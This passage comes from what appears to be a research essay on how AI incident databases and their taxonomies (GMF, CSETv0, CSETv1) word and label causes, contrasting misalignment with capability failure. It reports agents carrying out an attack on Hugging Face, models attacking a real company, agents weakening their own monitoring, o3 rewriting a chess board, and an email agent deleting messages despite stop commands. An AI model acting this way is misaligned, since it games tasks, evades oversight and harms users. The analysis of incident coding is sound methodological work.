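A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* made this kind of inference on the forum LessWrong. Researchers already knew that impossible tasks tend to produce reward hacking, and ExploitGym had many impossible tasks, so the reader concluded that the benchmark was a significant cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

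But Anthropic's results suggest that the tasks alone were not enough to cause the attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a task that no model could complete honestly. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. That supports a training-level explanation, although the test used another company's models in a much simpler setting. The LessWrong reader identified a condition that encourages the behaviour, but did not explain why some models respond to it and others do not.

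Anthropic's own incidents are harder for the expert to diagnose because they look alike from outside. All of them began with a misconfigured hacking exercise built by the same partner. Yet Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, while Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite evidence that its surroundings were real. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting. An expert who correctly diagnosed one incident and applied that diagnosis to the rest would have been wrong about some of them.

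Similar cases are still a good source of hypotheses, provided that the coder records them as hypotheses. Otherwise, readers can mistake guesses for evidence. Suppose one coder labels an incident "reward hacking" because it resembles an earlier case, and another coder cites that label when classifying a third incident. The database will then appear to contain three examples of reward hacking, when an investigator may have examined only the earliest case.

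## How records describe what a system did: "lied", "ignored", "tried"

A coder can pick up an unsupported cause from an incident's summary as easily as from an earlier label. Atherton and McGregor write that the editor's title and description "determine how an incident is understood and retrieved". If the editor writes in the title that an agent "ignored" its user, a human or machine coder may settle on a cause before opening a source or reaching the cause field.

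### Four kinds of verb

The verbs that writers use for AI systems fall into four groups, depending on how much the writer needs to know.

| Kind of verb | Examples | What the writer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare action | deleted, sent, entered | What happened, from a log, a witness or the damage |
| Failure | misread, misclassified, failed to detect | What the task required, what information the system had, and where it went wrong |
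| Attempt | tried to, sought to | What outcome the system was pursuing, for example because it switched to another route when the first one failed |
| Mental state or deceit | lied, panicked, knew | What information the system held when it acted and, for a lie, that it told someone otherwise |

Atherton's list of recent AIID titles includes examples of the first three groups. Waymo robotaxis "entered" closed construction zones, which anyone at the roadside could confirm. The chatbot Grok "misclassified" a video of Israel's prime minister as a deepfake, which an editor can check just by confirming that the video was real. In Incident 1497, a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court petition "tried to manipulate" an AI system called Galileu. Since the subject of "tried" is a piece of text, the aim must have belonged to whoever wrote it. Examples of the fourth group appear in headlines, such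 as one from LatestLY in which Replit's coding agent "goes rogue" and "lies".

"Lied" needs the most evidence. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a deceiver must both mislead someone with false information and privately hold an accurate picture of the facts. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passed every test. If the log shows that the agent had already seen a test fail, "lied" may be fair. If it never ran the tests, it made the claim up, which is bad but different from lying.

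"Ignored" could go in two of the groups. It may mean only that the system didn't act on an instruction, or that it registered the instruction and disregarded it. We say that a driver ignored a stop sign without knowing whether the driver saw it, and the same ambiguity in an incident record makes it hard to tell a capability failure from misalignment.

### What the AIID's rules cover

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" while the facts are disputed. Editors should leave out speculative motives, technical claims that the sources don't establish and, usually, their own interpretation of intent. For AI agents, they should name the power that the system exercised, such as deleting files or sending messages, which comes close to preferring verbs that describe only the action.

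None of these rules addresses human-like language about machines. The rule on motives would presumably stop an editor from writing that an agent deleted emails out of spite, but it's unclear whether it applies to "tried" or "ignored". The cautious adverbs don't settle this either, because they apply to any allegation. "Reportedly lied" could mean that a source documented a deception, or only that a source called a false statement a lie.

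The manual has a title template for technical failure, which begins with the system and a "failed action", and another for misuse. It has none for a system that competently did something nobody wanted, so an editor who starts from the templates will probably describe such an event as a failure.

### An agent that "tried" and an assistant that "misinterpreted"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, it started deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

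In the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent "Reportedly Tried to Delete" Yue's emails "Despite Stop Commands". The title alone suggests that the agent was intent on deletion, but the description adds Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction to wait when its software condensed older text. That capability failure would explain why the deletions began but not why they continued, since Yue's commands to stop were new messages. The agent may have read them and carried on, or they may not have reached it in time. A log would show which happened, but the record's only source report is a news article.

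"Tried" also suggests that the agent failed, but it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly. The title may therefore understate the harm, as well as overstate the agent's aim.

Other writers described the same event differently. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says the software "allegedly misinterpreted the instructions". LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* calls the event a "significant AI misalignment incident", and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent "went rogue". These accounts all rely on what Yue posted, so the writers reached different conclusions about the cause from the same evidence.

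The OECD's software writes both the summary of an event and the reason for its label, so the choice of verb is hard to separate from the coding. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent "malfunctioned by ignoring a critical safety rule", which covers both breakdown and defiance. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes the agent as "deleting emails uncontrollably", which sounds much more like a breakdown.

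By contrast, the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a mistake: "Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence". Gemini CLI is a command-line coding assistant. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder apparently failed, but the assistant proceeded as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files.

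That sequence supports a capability failure, but "misinterpreting" is still a claim about what happened inside the system. The word may have come from the assistant, which wrote in its apology that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful, and a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. The editor linked to Gupta's record of the session, so a coder can at least check the commands. A title such as "Gemini CLI Reportedly Overwrote User Files After Failing to Create Folder" would give readers more detail about the mechanism with fewer assumptions.

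People can also read a motive into this kind of deletion. *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, concerns the loss of a folder called "Claude-code-experiments", possibly in the same event. Its title describes the deletion as "targeting" a competitor, since another company makes Claude. To justify the word "targeting", someone would have to show that Gemini CLI deletes folders with "Claude" in their names more often than identical folders with other names.

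The best available explanation for how both Yue's case and Gupta's began is that an agent acted on missing or wrong information. But a coder who saw only the two AIID titles would probably file Yue's under misalignment and Gupta's under malfunction.

### Research on human-like wording

Computer scientists have worried about such wording for decades. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Drew McDermott's 1976 warning that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

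Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, devised a way to measure it. They hide the name of the system in a sentence and have a language model guess the missing word. The score compares the probability of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", with that of non-human ones, such as "it":

A = ln(P(human) / P(non-human))

A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. Cheng and colleagues scored sentences from about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, 55,000 in computational linguistics, and 14,000 news headlines. Wording that treats systems as human had increased in both sets of abstracts since 2007, and it was more common in the headlines than in the abstracts. This is a concern for a database built largely from press reports.

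Verbs typical of high-scoring sentences included "try", "attempt", "deceive" and "hide". In computational linguistics, they also included "fail", "ignore" and "interpret". An editor who replaces "tried to delete" with "misinterpreted" may therefore change only the implied cause and keep the human-like language.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, updated the measurement by counting abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above 0. Across 158,847 computer science papers, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The score measures how a sentence is worded, so "The model tried to delete the log" gets the same score whether or not it is true.

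The wording may also matter less to readers than its critics assume. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Most read explanatory articles written in either human-like or plainer language. When results for language models and recommendation systems were combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, including how people ranked the responsibility of users, developers and AI systems for harm, and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 read warnings about AI's dangers and then viewed its effect on society more negatively, so a single reading session could change opinions.

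That is a good reason not to assume that verbs have a large effect. But Hou and colleagues varied the wording of the background reading, not the descriptions of the harmful events that people judged. A coder has to classify the event that the verb describes.

### What one event can show

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised the language of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into the signs of animals they had raised. In one paper, for example, models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use, and the paper's title said that models often "know" when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues objected that sorting other people's transcripts is different from being aware of one's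 own situation.

They didn't reject every such verb. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 attempted to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, and they accepted that "hack" was warranted. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

The two chess findings differ in repetition, which a typical incident record lacks because it describes a single event. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who says a serve was out when it was in. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and we need to see more calls to know which.

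Verbs that make the system the actor can also leave people out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that such descriptions may conceal the roles of those who develop, configure and deploy AI systems. "The agent deleted her emails" is accurate but omits who built an agent that could delete emails without a separate confirmation.

### When "tried" is the accurate word

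Plain wording can also leave out what an action was for. In strictly plain terms, o3 ran commands that changed a file during its chess games, which is true of most of what a coding agent does. "Tried to win by rewriting the board" includes the purpose of the commands, and it supports the prediction that the model may look for another way to win if someone locks that file.

The loss is greater across a whole database. Suppose one agent edits the tests that its code failed, another deletes a log of its errors, and a third sends a false progress report. If the records use only the verbs "edited", "deleted" and "sent", a researcher would have little reason to connect the three incidents. If all three agents were trying to make failed work look successful, the records omit that shared aim, which is the most important fact about the incidents. Plain wording is also not neutral in practice, because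 a coder who reads nothing about an aim may assume a malfunction.

There is sometimes evidence for wording that attributes goals to a system. A single news story about Claude Mythos 5's attack couldn't have justified the phrase "disregarded the evidence", but Anthropic's reruns provide some support for it.

For most records, the best default is probably to state only what the system did and how that related to the instruction, as in "deleted emails without the approval she had required". An editor can check that wording without having to infer the agent's aims, and it keeps the fact that makes the case interesting. "Tried" is reasonable if a source documents that the system persisted or switched to another approach, provided the description includes that evidence.

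### Testing whether verbs change labels

No one appears to have measured how these verbs affect incident labels. Hou and colleagues noted that few controlled experiments test how language affects views of AI, and the two recent ones they discuss dealt with judgements of AI products.

To test whether wording affects how coders label causes, researchers could take 60 records whose sources leave the cause open and write four versions of each, such as "deleted the emails", "mistakenly deleted the emails", "set out to delete the emails and did so" and "knowingly deleted the emails". All four versions must describe the same outcome, which rules out "tried to delete". Each of 40 coders would see every record once, in a randomly chosen version, and fill in the same cause field, with "unknown" as an option. That would give about 600 labels for each type of wording. If coders chose "intentional" for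 20% of the plain versions and 45% of the "set out to" versions, the wording would account for the 25-point difference.

The researchers could then repeat the test with the source reports attached to see whether coders rely less on the verb when they have more to read. A language model could also label all 240 versions, each in a fresh session. This would cost little and would test the kind of coder that MIT's tracker and the OECD's monitor already use.

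## The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

Researchers can't easily count causes from editors' descriptions, even carefully worded ones, so they need labels. For technical causes, the AIID has the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* because outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. GMF coders infer the cause from press reports, similar past incidents and general technical knowledge rather than leave it blank.

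Pittaras and McGregor hoped that incident reports would reveal something about the alignment of deployed systems as well as their ordinary faults. GMF has a label for a misaligned objective, but its workflow makes misalignment hard to spot, and coders seem to have largely stopped applying the label before the recent wave of incidents involving AI agents.

### What a GMF coder records

GMF has three sets of labels:

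- **AI System Goals** are the tasks that systems do in the real world, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition".
- **AI Methods and Technologies** describe how a system works. Examples are "Transformer", the design behind most language models, and "Collaborative Filtering", which recommends to one person what similar people liked.
- **AI Failure Causes** are technical reasons for the harm. An example is "Concept Drift", in which the world changes after training and the patterns a system learned no longer hold.

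A failure cause can lie in a system's specification as well as its engineering, so a badly chosen training reward would count as one. An incident can also have several causes, so a coder could give Incident 1627, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, one label for the misconfigured test and another for the model's behaviour.

Each label has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. The list is open, so coders can create a new label when none fits. Pittaras and McGregor wanted the list to develop along with the views of AI safety researchers.

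The coder marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies, or "potential" if it probably does. The coder also attaches snippets, which are passages from the reports that support the label, and can add a comment explaining the choice. Readers can then trace each label back to its evidence.

### From the goal to the cause

The workflow starts with what reporters usually know and ends with what they usually don't. In the final version of their paper, from 2023, Pittaras and McGregor give six steps:

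1. Code the system's goal from the incident reports.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal, along with their method labels.
3. Gather relevant technical knowledge from experts.
4. Infer the likely methods from all of this material.
5. Use those methods to update the pool of similar incidents.
6. Infer the likely failure causes from the reports, the goal and method labels, the failure labels on similar incidents, and expert knowledge.

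In the fourth step, written M | I, G, M_H, T, the coder judges which methods (M) apply, given the incident's reports (I), its goal (G), the methods of similar historical incidents (M_H) and technical knowledge (T). The notation resembles conditional probability, but the coder doesn't calculate anything.

### Facebook's "good morning" mistranslation

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the workflow on Incident 72, which the AI Incident Database dates to October 2017. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to one of the reports, and Israeli police arrested him.

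The coder takes the goal, "Translation", directly from the reports. Searching for that goal retrieves two other incidents. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a popular Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. These cases prompt the coder to consult expert knowledge about how translation models represent text, the biases they pick up, and their trouble with languages with little training text. The coder then chooses "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" as methods, and "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data" as failure causes.

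The evidence for these labels varies a lot. "Neural Network" is well supported, because a report says Facebook had announced a switch to neural machine translation that August. "Limited Training Data" is plausible, because another passage explains that Arabic's many dialects make translation mistakes common. But none of the passages in the example shows how much text in the man's dialect the system was trained on. "Distributional Bias" seems to come more from the retrieved incidents than from the reports about this one. Google Translate may have learned a skewed association between gender and hard work, but that doesn't show that a skewed association turned "good morning" into a threat. The software might have mishandled an unusual spelling.

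Facebook could have tested the data explanation by training a copy of the system on more text in the dialect and translating the post again. Without such a test, the causes given in the example remain reasonable hypotheses.

### The pilot and the current counts

For the pilot, machine learning and AI safety researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. On average they gave each incident 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, or about 304 labels in all. They marked 48.7% of the labels "known" and 51.3% "potential".

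That near-even split probably makes the failure causes look more certain than they were, because it includes the goals, which coders nearly always know. If all of the roughly 49 goal labels were "known", only about 39% of the method and failure labels were "known".

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now lists the five most common labels in each field. As of July 2026, these were the failure causes:

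| Most common "known" failures | Incidents | Most common "potential" failures | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

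"Generalization Failure" normally means that a system performs worse in situations unlike those it trained on, which is a capability failure. Some of the other labels aren't clearly causes. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" describes a danger, and applying it to a chatbot that spread a falsehood nearly restates the incident. "Lack of Transparency" can stop engineers from finding a fault but doesn't usually cause it.

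### Few recent incidents have GMF labels

In 2024, GMF covered a quarter of the database, with 188 labelled incidents by Paeth and colleagues' count. Its share has since shrunk, and is now about 10% if coders have labelled no more incidents.

Coders seem to have labelled very few new incidents. Every count on a 2025 copy of the French version of the AI Incident Database page matches the count for July 2026. Coders might have added rarer labels that the page doesn't show, but labelling many new incidents would probably have changed the count for at least one common label. The database kept growing, and Atherton reported about 100 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 alone.

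Three records in the AI Incident Database fit this pattern. Incident 281, about self-harm videos that got past YouTube's moderation in 2019, has GMF labels. Incident 476 has none, although it concerns the 2015 Paris attacks, so labelling may depend more on when editors added an incident than on when the event happened. Incident 873, from December 2024, has only MIT labels.

The most common goals also suggest an older set of systems. "Autonomous Driving" has 37 incidents and "Face Recognition" has 24, compared with 18 for "Chatbot". "Code Generation" appears once as a potential goal and isn't among the five most common known goals.

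Paeth and colleagues point out that GMF focuses on technical failures, whereas the AIID also includes harm from systems that worked as designed, such as deepfake generators. GMF therefore doesn't need to cover every incident, but its focus doesn't explain why coders would skip agents that attacked real companies or deleted people's files.

The whole backlog could also be coded. Pittaras and McGregor reported that an incident took 3 to 5 minutes to code when suitable labels existed, and 20 to 30 minutes when the coder also had to create labels. At those speeds, coding the remaining 1,650 or so incidents would take between 80 and 820 hours.

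### A goal in GMF is a task

GMF's goal labels, such as "Face Recognition", describe jobs that people gave to systems. A coder can choose one from a product description without knowing what the system did. The word "goal" can mislead readers about this. Pittaras and McGregor define the goal as what the system "was trying to achieve", which sounds like a claim about its behaviour. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) goes further and describes GMF as connecting harms to "system intentions".

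For the attack on Hugging Face, a GMF coder would probably choose a goal like "Cybersecurity Testing", the task that OpenAI had set. The agents' main aim, learning how the exercises were scored, doesn't belong in GMF's goal field, because nobody had assigned it to them.

Recording the task is still useful, because we can't call behaviour misaligned without knowing what people wanted from the system. But the goal field has no place for what the system pursued instead, so a coder who suspects a mismatch has to record it as a failure cause.

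### The "Misaligned Objective" label

GMF has a failure label for misalignment, "Misaligned Objective". It appears on a developers' test copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1* page, which concerns the YouTube Kids app. Between 2015 and 2018, the app exposed children to videos containing violence, sex and drugs. Many of the videos imitated cartoons such as Peppa Pig.

The coder assigned this incident three known and five potential failure causes. The known causes were "Tuning Issues", "Lack of Adversarial Robustness" and "Adversarial Data". The potential causes were "Misaligned Objective", "Concept Drift", "Generalization Failure", "Misconfigured Aggregation" and "Distributional Bias".

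"Adversarial Data" fits the filtering part of the event. People had disguised unsuitable videos as cartoons, and YouTube's filters failed to recognise them, which is a capability failure. But YouTube's recommendation system also suggested the videos to children. If YouTube had built that system to find whatever a viewer would watch next, the system might have met that goal very well by showing imitation cartoons to children who liked cartoons. The failure would then be a specification error, and arguably misalignment.

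The label alone doesn't show whether the coder meant the filters or the recommendations. The live *Incident 1* page in the AI Incident Database includes a snippet about recommendations, but that snippet supports the goal labels. It describes algorithms looking for videos that "you may want to watch" and doesn't mention how YouTube measured the algorithms' success.

It's also unclear what "Misaligned Objective" covers, because the database's GMF page defines the fields but not the individual labels. The label could refer to a badly chosen reward, an aim that a system acquired in training, or both.

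Coders can't have used this label often, because it isn't among the five most common in either half of the table. It applies to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and at most 15 as a potential one, and the true numbers could be far lower. No label for reward hacking or sycophancy is among the most common either.

Even a count of one wouldn't show that misalignment was rare. With an open list, coders couldn't choose a label that nobody had created yet, so a missing label doesn't mean that they considered the cause and rejected it. Some misalignment could also be filed under "Generalization Failure". If a system learns an aim that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later, it has generalised badly, even if it pursues that aim competently. Most of the 68 known cases are probably simpler failures, given how many GMF incidents involve driving and face recognition, but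 the label would fit those and misalignment alike.

### When old labels guide new ones

GMF coders look at earlier labels before choosing new ones, so an early guess can influence later labels when the reports contain too little information to correct it.

Suppose the database has two chatbot incidents, one labelled "Generalization Failure" and the other "Misaligned Objective". Coders then label 100 new chatbot incidents, one at a time, from reports that contain no evidence either way. Each time, the coder picks one of the two labels with a probability equal to its share of the labels so far. This is a Pólya urn, and when it starts with one label of each kind, every total from 0 to 100 new "Misaligned Objective" labels is equally likely. The total would depend mostly on chance in the first few choices, and the true causes of the incidents would not affect it.

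The effect should be weaker with real coders, who have some evidence and don't copy labels so mechanically. But GMF's safeguard, the distinction between "known" and "potential" causes, doesn't remove it. Pittaras and McGregor tell coders to choose between the two labels using everything they have gathered, including historical incidents. A few "potential" labels on old incidents could therefore help turn a guess about a new one into a "known" cause. If coders used "known" only for causes that the reports themselves established, a researcher could avoid most of the circularity by discarding the "potential" labels.

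Coders also have a reason to choose an old label that nearly fits over a new one that fits better, because they can finish in a few minutes if they reuse a label.

Searching by goal is also a poor way to find precedents for misalignment. Earlier driving incidents can help a coder understand a new one, because a camera's detection failures depend heavily on its task and technology. But a coding agent that rewrites its tests and a chatbot that flatters its users may share a cause, if training rewarded both according to a flawed measure of success. The initial search would not connect them because they have different GMF goals. The later search by method would help only a little, since "Transformer" applies to nearly every modern language model.

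These labels are also used outside research. Paeth and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, the labels powered the AIID's Risk Checklists, a feature that finds past incidents to illustrate the risks of a particular kind of system. A developer planning a chatbot could use it to look up known failures, but might mostly find causes that earlier coders had thought of.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

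Pittaras and McGregor defend GMF on the grounds that it records its uncertainty openly. Because a tentative label comes with a snippet and a comment, later researchers can check it and upgrade or downgrade it when they learn more. They expected early versions of the data to be noisy, and proposed that research-grade versions meet minimum standards for the supporting evidence, the number of coders and the agreement between coders.

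Paeth and colleagues, who include both of GMF's creators, add that waiting for complete information wouldn't solve the problem, because even developers may lack the necessary logs. Some causes would therefore remain unknown even under mandatory reporting. They note that aviation and computer security keep incident records despite similar uncertainty.

This is a good argument for recording tentative causes, but two levels of confidence aren't enough. There are four possible explanations for why the coding agent changed a company's billing system. If exactly one is right and the coder finds them equally likely, each has a 25% chance. None is "probably" the cause, so a coder who follows GMF's definitions would record none of them. The record would look the same as one that nobody had analysed. A third level, such as "possible", would let the coder list all four.

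Pittaras and McGregor also treat disagreement between coders as a sign that the system and its failure are opaque, ambiguous or hard to diagnose. That must often be true, but coders can also disagree because the labels overlap. After a driving accident, one coder might choose "Limited Dataset" and another "Generalization Failure", even though both believe that the car's training data had too few examples of snow. Paeth and colleagues found that coders using the CSET taxonomy still varied after its definitions had been repeatedly improved, partly because they brought different cultural and personal experiences.

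Agreement between coders is also hard to interpret, because Pittaras and McGregor planned to show new coders the labels that people with other kinds of expertise had already assigned. Seeing those labels could alert a coder to a cause they would have missed, but it could also lead them to accept a colleague's guess. If coders first chose their labels independently, researchers could measure how much they agreed and how many changed their minds after seeing the other labels.

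## The two CSET taxonomies

GMF coders may infer a cause that no report establishes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) became more cautious about recording causes. Its first taxonomy for the AIID, CSETv0, had a field for why a system failed, which included a label that came close to recording misalignment. CSET left that field out of its second taxonomy, CSETv1, which mainly classifies harm.

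### Three causes in CSETv0

CSETv0 launched in July 2021 as the AIID's first complete taxonomy. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) credits a small team, including CSET's Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, and a changing group of Georgetown students who labelled the incidents.

The field "Causative factors within AI system" listed three causes and an option for unknown. The table gives their definitions and counts from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

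| Label | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc" | 45 |
| Robustness | The system "operated unsafely because of features or changes in its environment", or in its inputs | 35 |
| Assurance | The system "could not be adequately monitored or controlled during operation" | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | | 22 |

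These counts add up to 118, but CSET labelled only 100 incidents with this edition, so some incidents have more than one cause.

Coders marked the cause unknown in only 22 cases, although press reports reveal little about training. The definitions don't require coders to know how a system was trained. A coder can choose "Specification" if a system plainly did something its makers didn't want, without knowing why.

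### Could "Specification" have recorded misalignment?

CSET used the same three causes in a policy brief published that month, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), which credits the scheme to researchers at the AI company DeepMind. The brief defines a specification failure as one where a system is "trying to achieve something subtly different" from what the people who built or run it wanted. This is very close to misalignment, and the brief treats reward hacking as a related type of specification problem.

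In one of the brief's invented examples, managers tell the software running a computer chip factory to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software sends commands that make the factory's lithography machines overheat and melt. With no chips to package, the line never starts, so it can't have an unplanned outage. A coder using the brief's definition would have had an obvious label for this failure.

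The database's definition leaves out "trying to achieve", so the behaviour only has to differ from what people intended, which is true of almost any failure. For example, the makers of the delivery robot in Chicago didn't intend it to hit a bus shelter. "Robustness" suits that crash better, because the robot failed to detect glass, but under these definitions a coder could add "Specification" too.

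The 45 "Specification" incidents therefore can't be used as a count of misalignment. They aren't a reliable upper limit either, because some misaligned behaviour could fall under "Assurance", which Arnold and Toner use for systems that resist control, including those that learned to do so in training. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring might have received both labels.

A later CSET brief offers a way to divide the category. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification:

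- The **ideal specification** is what the designer really wants.
- The **design specification** is the objective the designer actually builds in, which is usually a simplified substitute.
- The **revealed specification** is what the system does in use.

They apply this to a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool learned to rate résumés lower if they contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The main gap here is between the ideal and the design. The tool did roughly what Amazon had built it to do, and we can explain its ratings without supposing that it had its own aims.

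A gap between the design and the behaviour may mean that the system learned another aim in training, or that it is simply bad at the task. CSETv0's "Specification" label covers both cases, as well as mistakes like Amazon's. Recording which gap the coder saw would at least have separated mistakes like Amazon's from the other two, although telling a learned aim from incompetence would have taken more evidence.

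### Whose intent CSETv0 recorded

CSETv0 also had a field called "Probable level of intent". Coders chose "Accident" for 72 incidents, "Unclear" for 24 and "Deliberate or expected" for 4.

The last label applies if the system probably "acted more or less as expected" in the view of at least one person or organisation responsible for it. "Accident" applies if the harm probably arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. The label therefore depends on what people expected, whatever the system itself was aiming for. The bus shelter crash and Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company would both be accidents.

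Expecting a behaviour is also different from intending it. Suppose a video company knows that its recommendation system shows extremist material to some users and regrets this, but leaves the system running. The company expected the behaviour, so the incident would get the same label as one in which the company wanted the harm.

The autonomy field is no better a substitute for goal-directedness, because it measures human involvement. "High" means that no human takes part in carrying out the system's action, "Medium" that a human oversees it, and "Low" that the system only supports a human's decision. Coders chose "High" for 31 incidents, "Medium" for 36 and "Low" for 14. An unsupervised delivery robot has high autonomy even when it fails because it didn't detect glass. A chatbot that learned in training to flatter people may be misaligned, but it could have low autonomy if it only gives advice,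 since the user decides whether to act on it.

### The four elements of AI harm

CSET spent about a year labelling roughly 100 incidents and used that experience to design a new scheme. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents it as a general framework that other organisations can adapt, so that they can compare and combine their data. CSETv1 is CSET's own adaptation for the AIID.

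Under the framework, an AI harm must have four elements:

1. an entity, such as a person, company or place, that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue (a harm that happened, or one that reasonably could have) that
3. someone can directly link to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The link requires that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently, much like the AIID's own "but-for" test. The system doesn't have to be the only cause.

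Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with two crashes. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI didn't contribute to the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late, so this was an AI harm.

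The framework deliberately leaves open how the system was involved. Hoffmann and Frase point out that AI can cause harm without failing. People can misuse it to hurt others or make mistakes when operating it, and a system that works as expected can still harm those it affects. CSETv0's causes suited accidents, a term that nominally excludes purposeful harm, as Paeth and colleagues note. The new framework can include such harm, for example a deepfake made by software that worked as intended.

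CSETv1 still has a field about intent: "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" If the answer is yes, the coder also records whether the reported harm was the expected one. This could distinguish a weapon that hit its intended target from one that hit a school. But the field again covers only the intent of the people who built or deployed the system, so a coder would answer "no" for an agent that pursued an aim nobody gave it.

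The autonomy field also remains, with clearer definitions and numbered levels. At level 1, the system operates without simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, a human watches the system and can override it in real time. At level 3, the system only provides information, and a human chooses what to do.

Some of the other fields have become more relevant since CSET designed them. One records whether the AI was interacting with another AI. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes this as very rare and gives the example of two chatbots in conversation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would be a more recent example.

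### How CSET coded incidents

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The database keeps each annotator's records separately, so researchers can study how often the two agreed.

CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since discontinued the annotation, according to the documentation for the taxonomy's repository (CSET, 2023). Paeth and colleagues counted fewer labelled incidents in 2024, 214, perhaps because some records had not yet been published. The CSETv1 labels stop before most of the recent incidents involving AI agents.

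CSET's coders had less freedom to guess than GMF's. Under the rules on the AI Incident Database page, they should describe a system in as much detail as the reports allow, and enter "unclear" if they don't know its technical methods. They should record discrimination only if there is clear evidence of it, not because they would expect it from that kind of system. They can still make some inferences, such as recording a type of input that probably contributed to the harm when a report doesn't mention what data the system used.

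Hoffmann and Frase attribute this caution to the lack of technical detail in the AIID's reports. They therefore advise the framework's users to choose fields that their data can support. CSET followed this advice when it stopped distinguishing actual from potential harm for intangible harms such as hate speech, partly because AIID reports often had too little detail.

Even harm can be hard to code. A Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Hoffmann and Frase note that some would call this a disappointment for fans, while others might see emotional distress and therefore harm. Coders disagreed more often about intangible harms like this than about tangible ones, and they identified deaths most consistently.

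It would be reasonable to leave out causes for the same reason, though Hoffmann and Frase don't give this reason. But CSET didn't have to remove the field for lack of evidence, because CSETv0's coders could already choose "Unknown/unclear". CSET could have kept that option and required better evidence for the others.

### What CSET gained and lost

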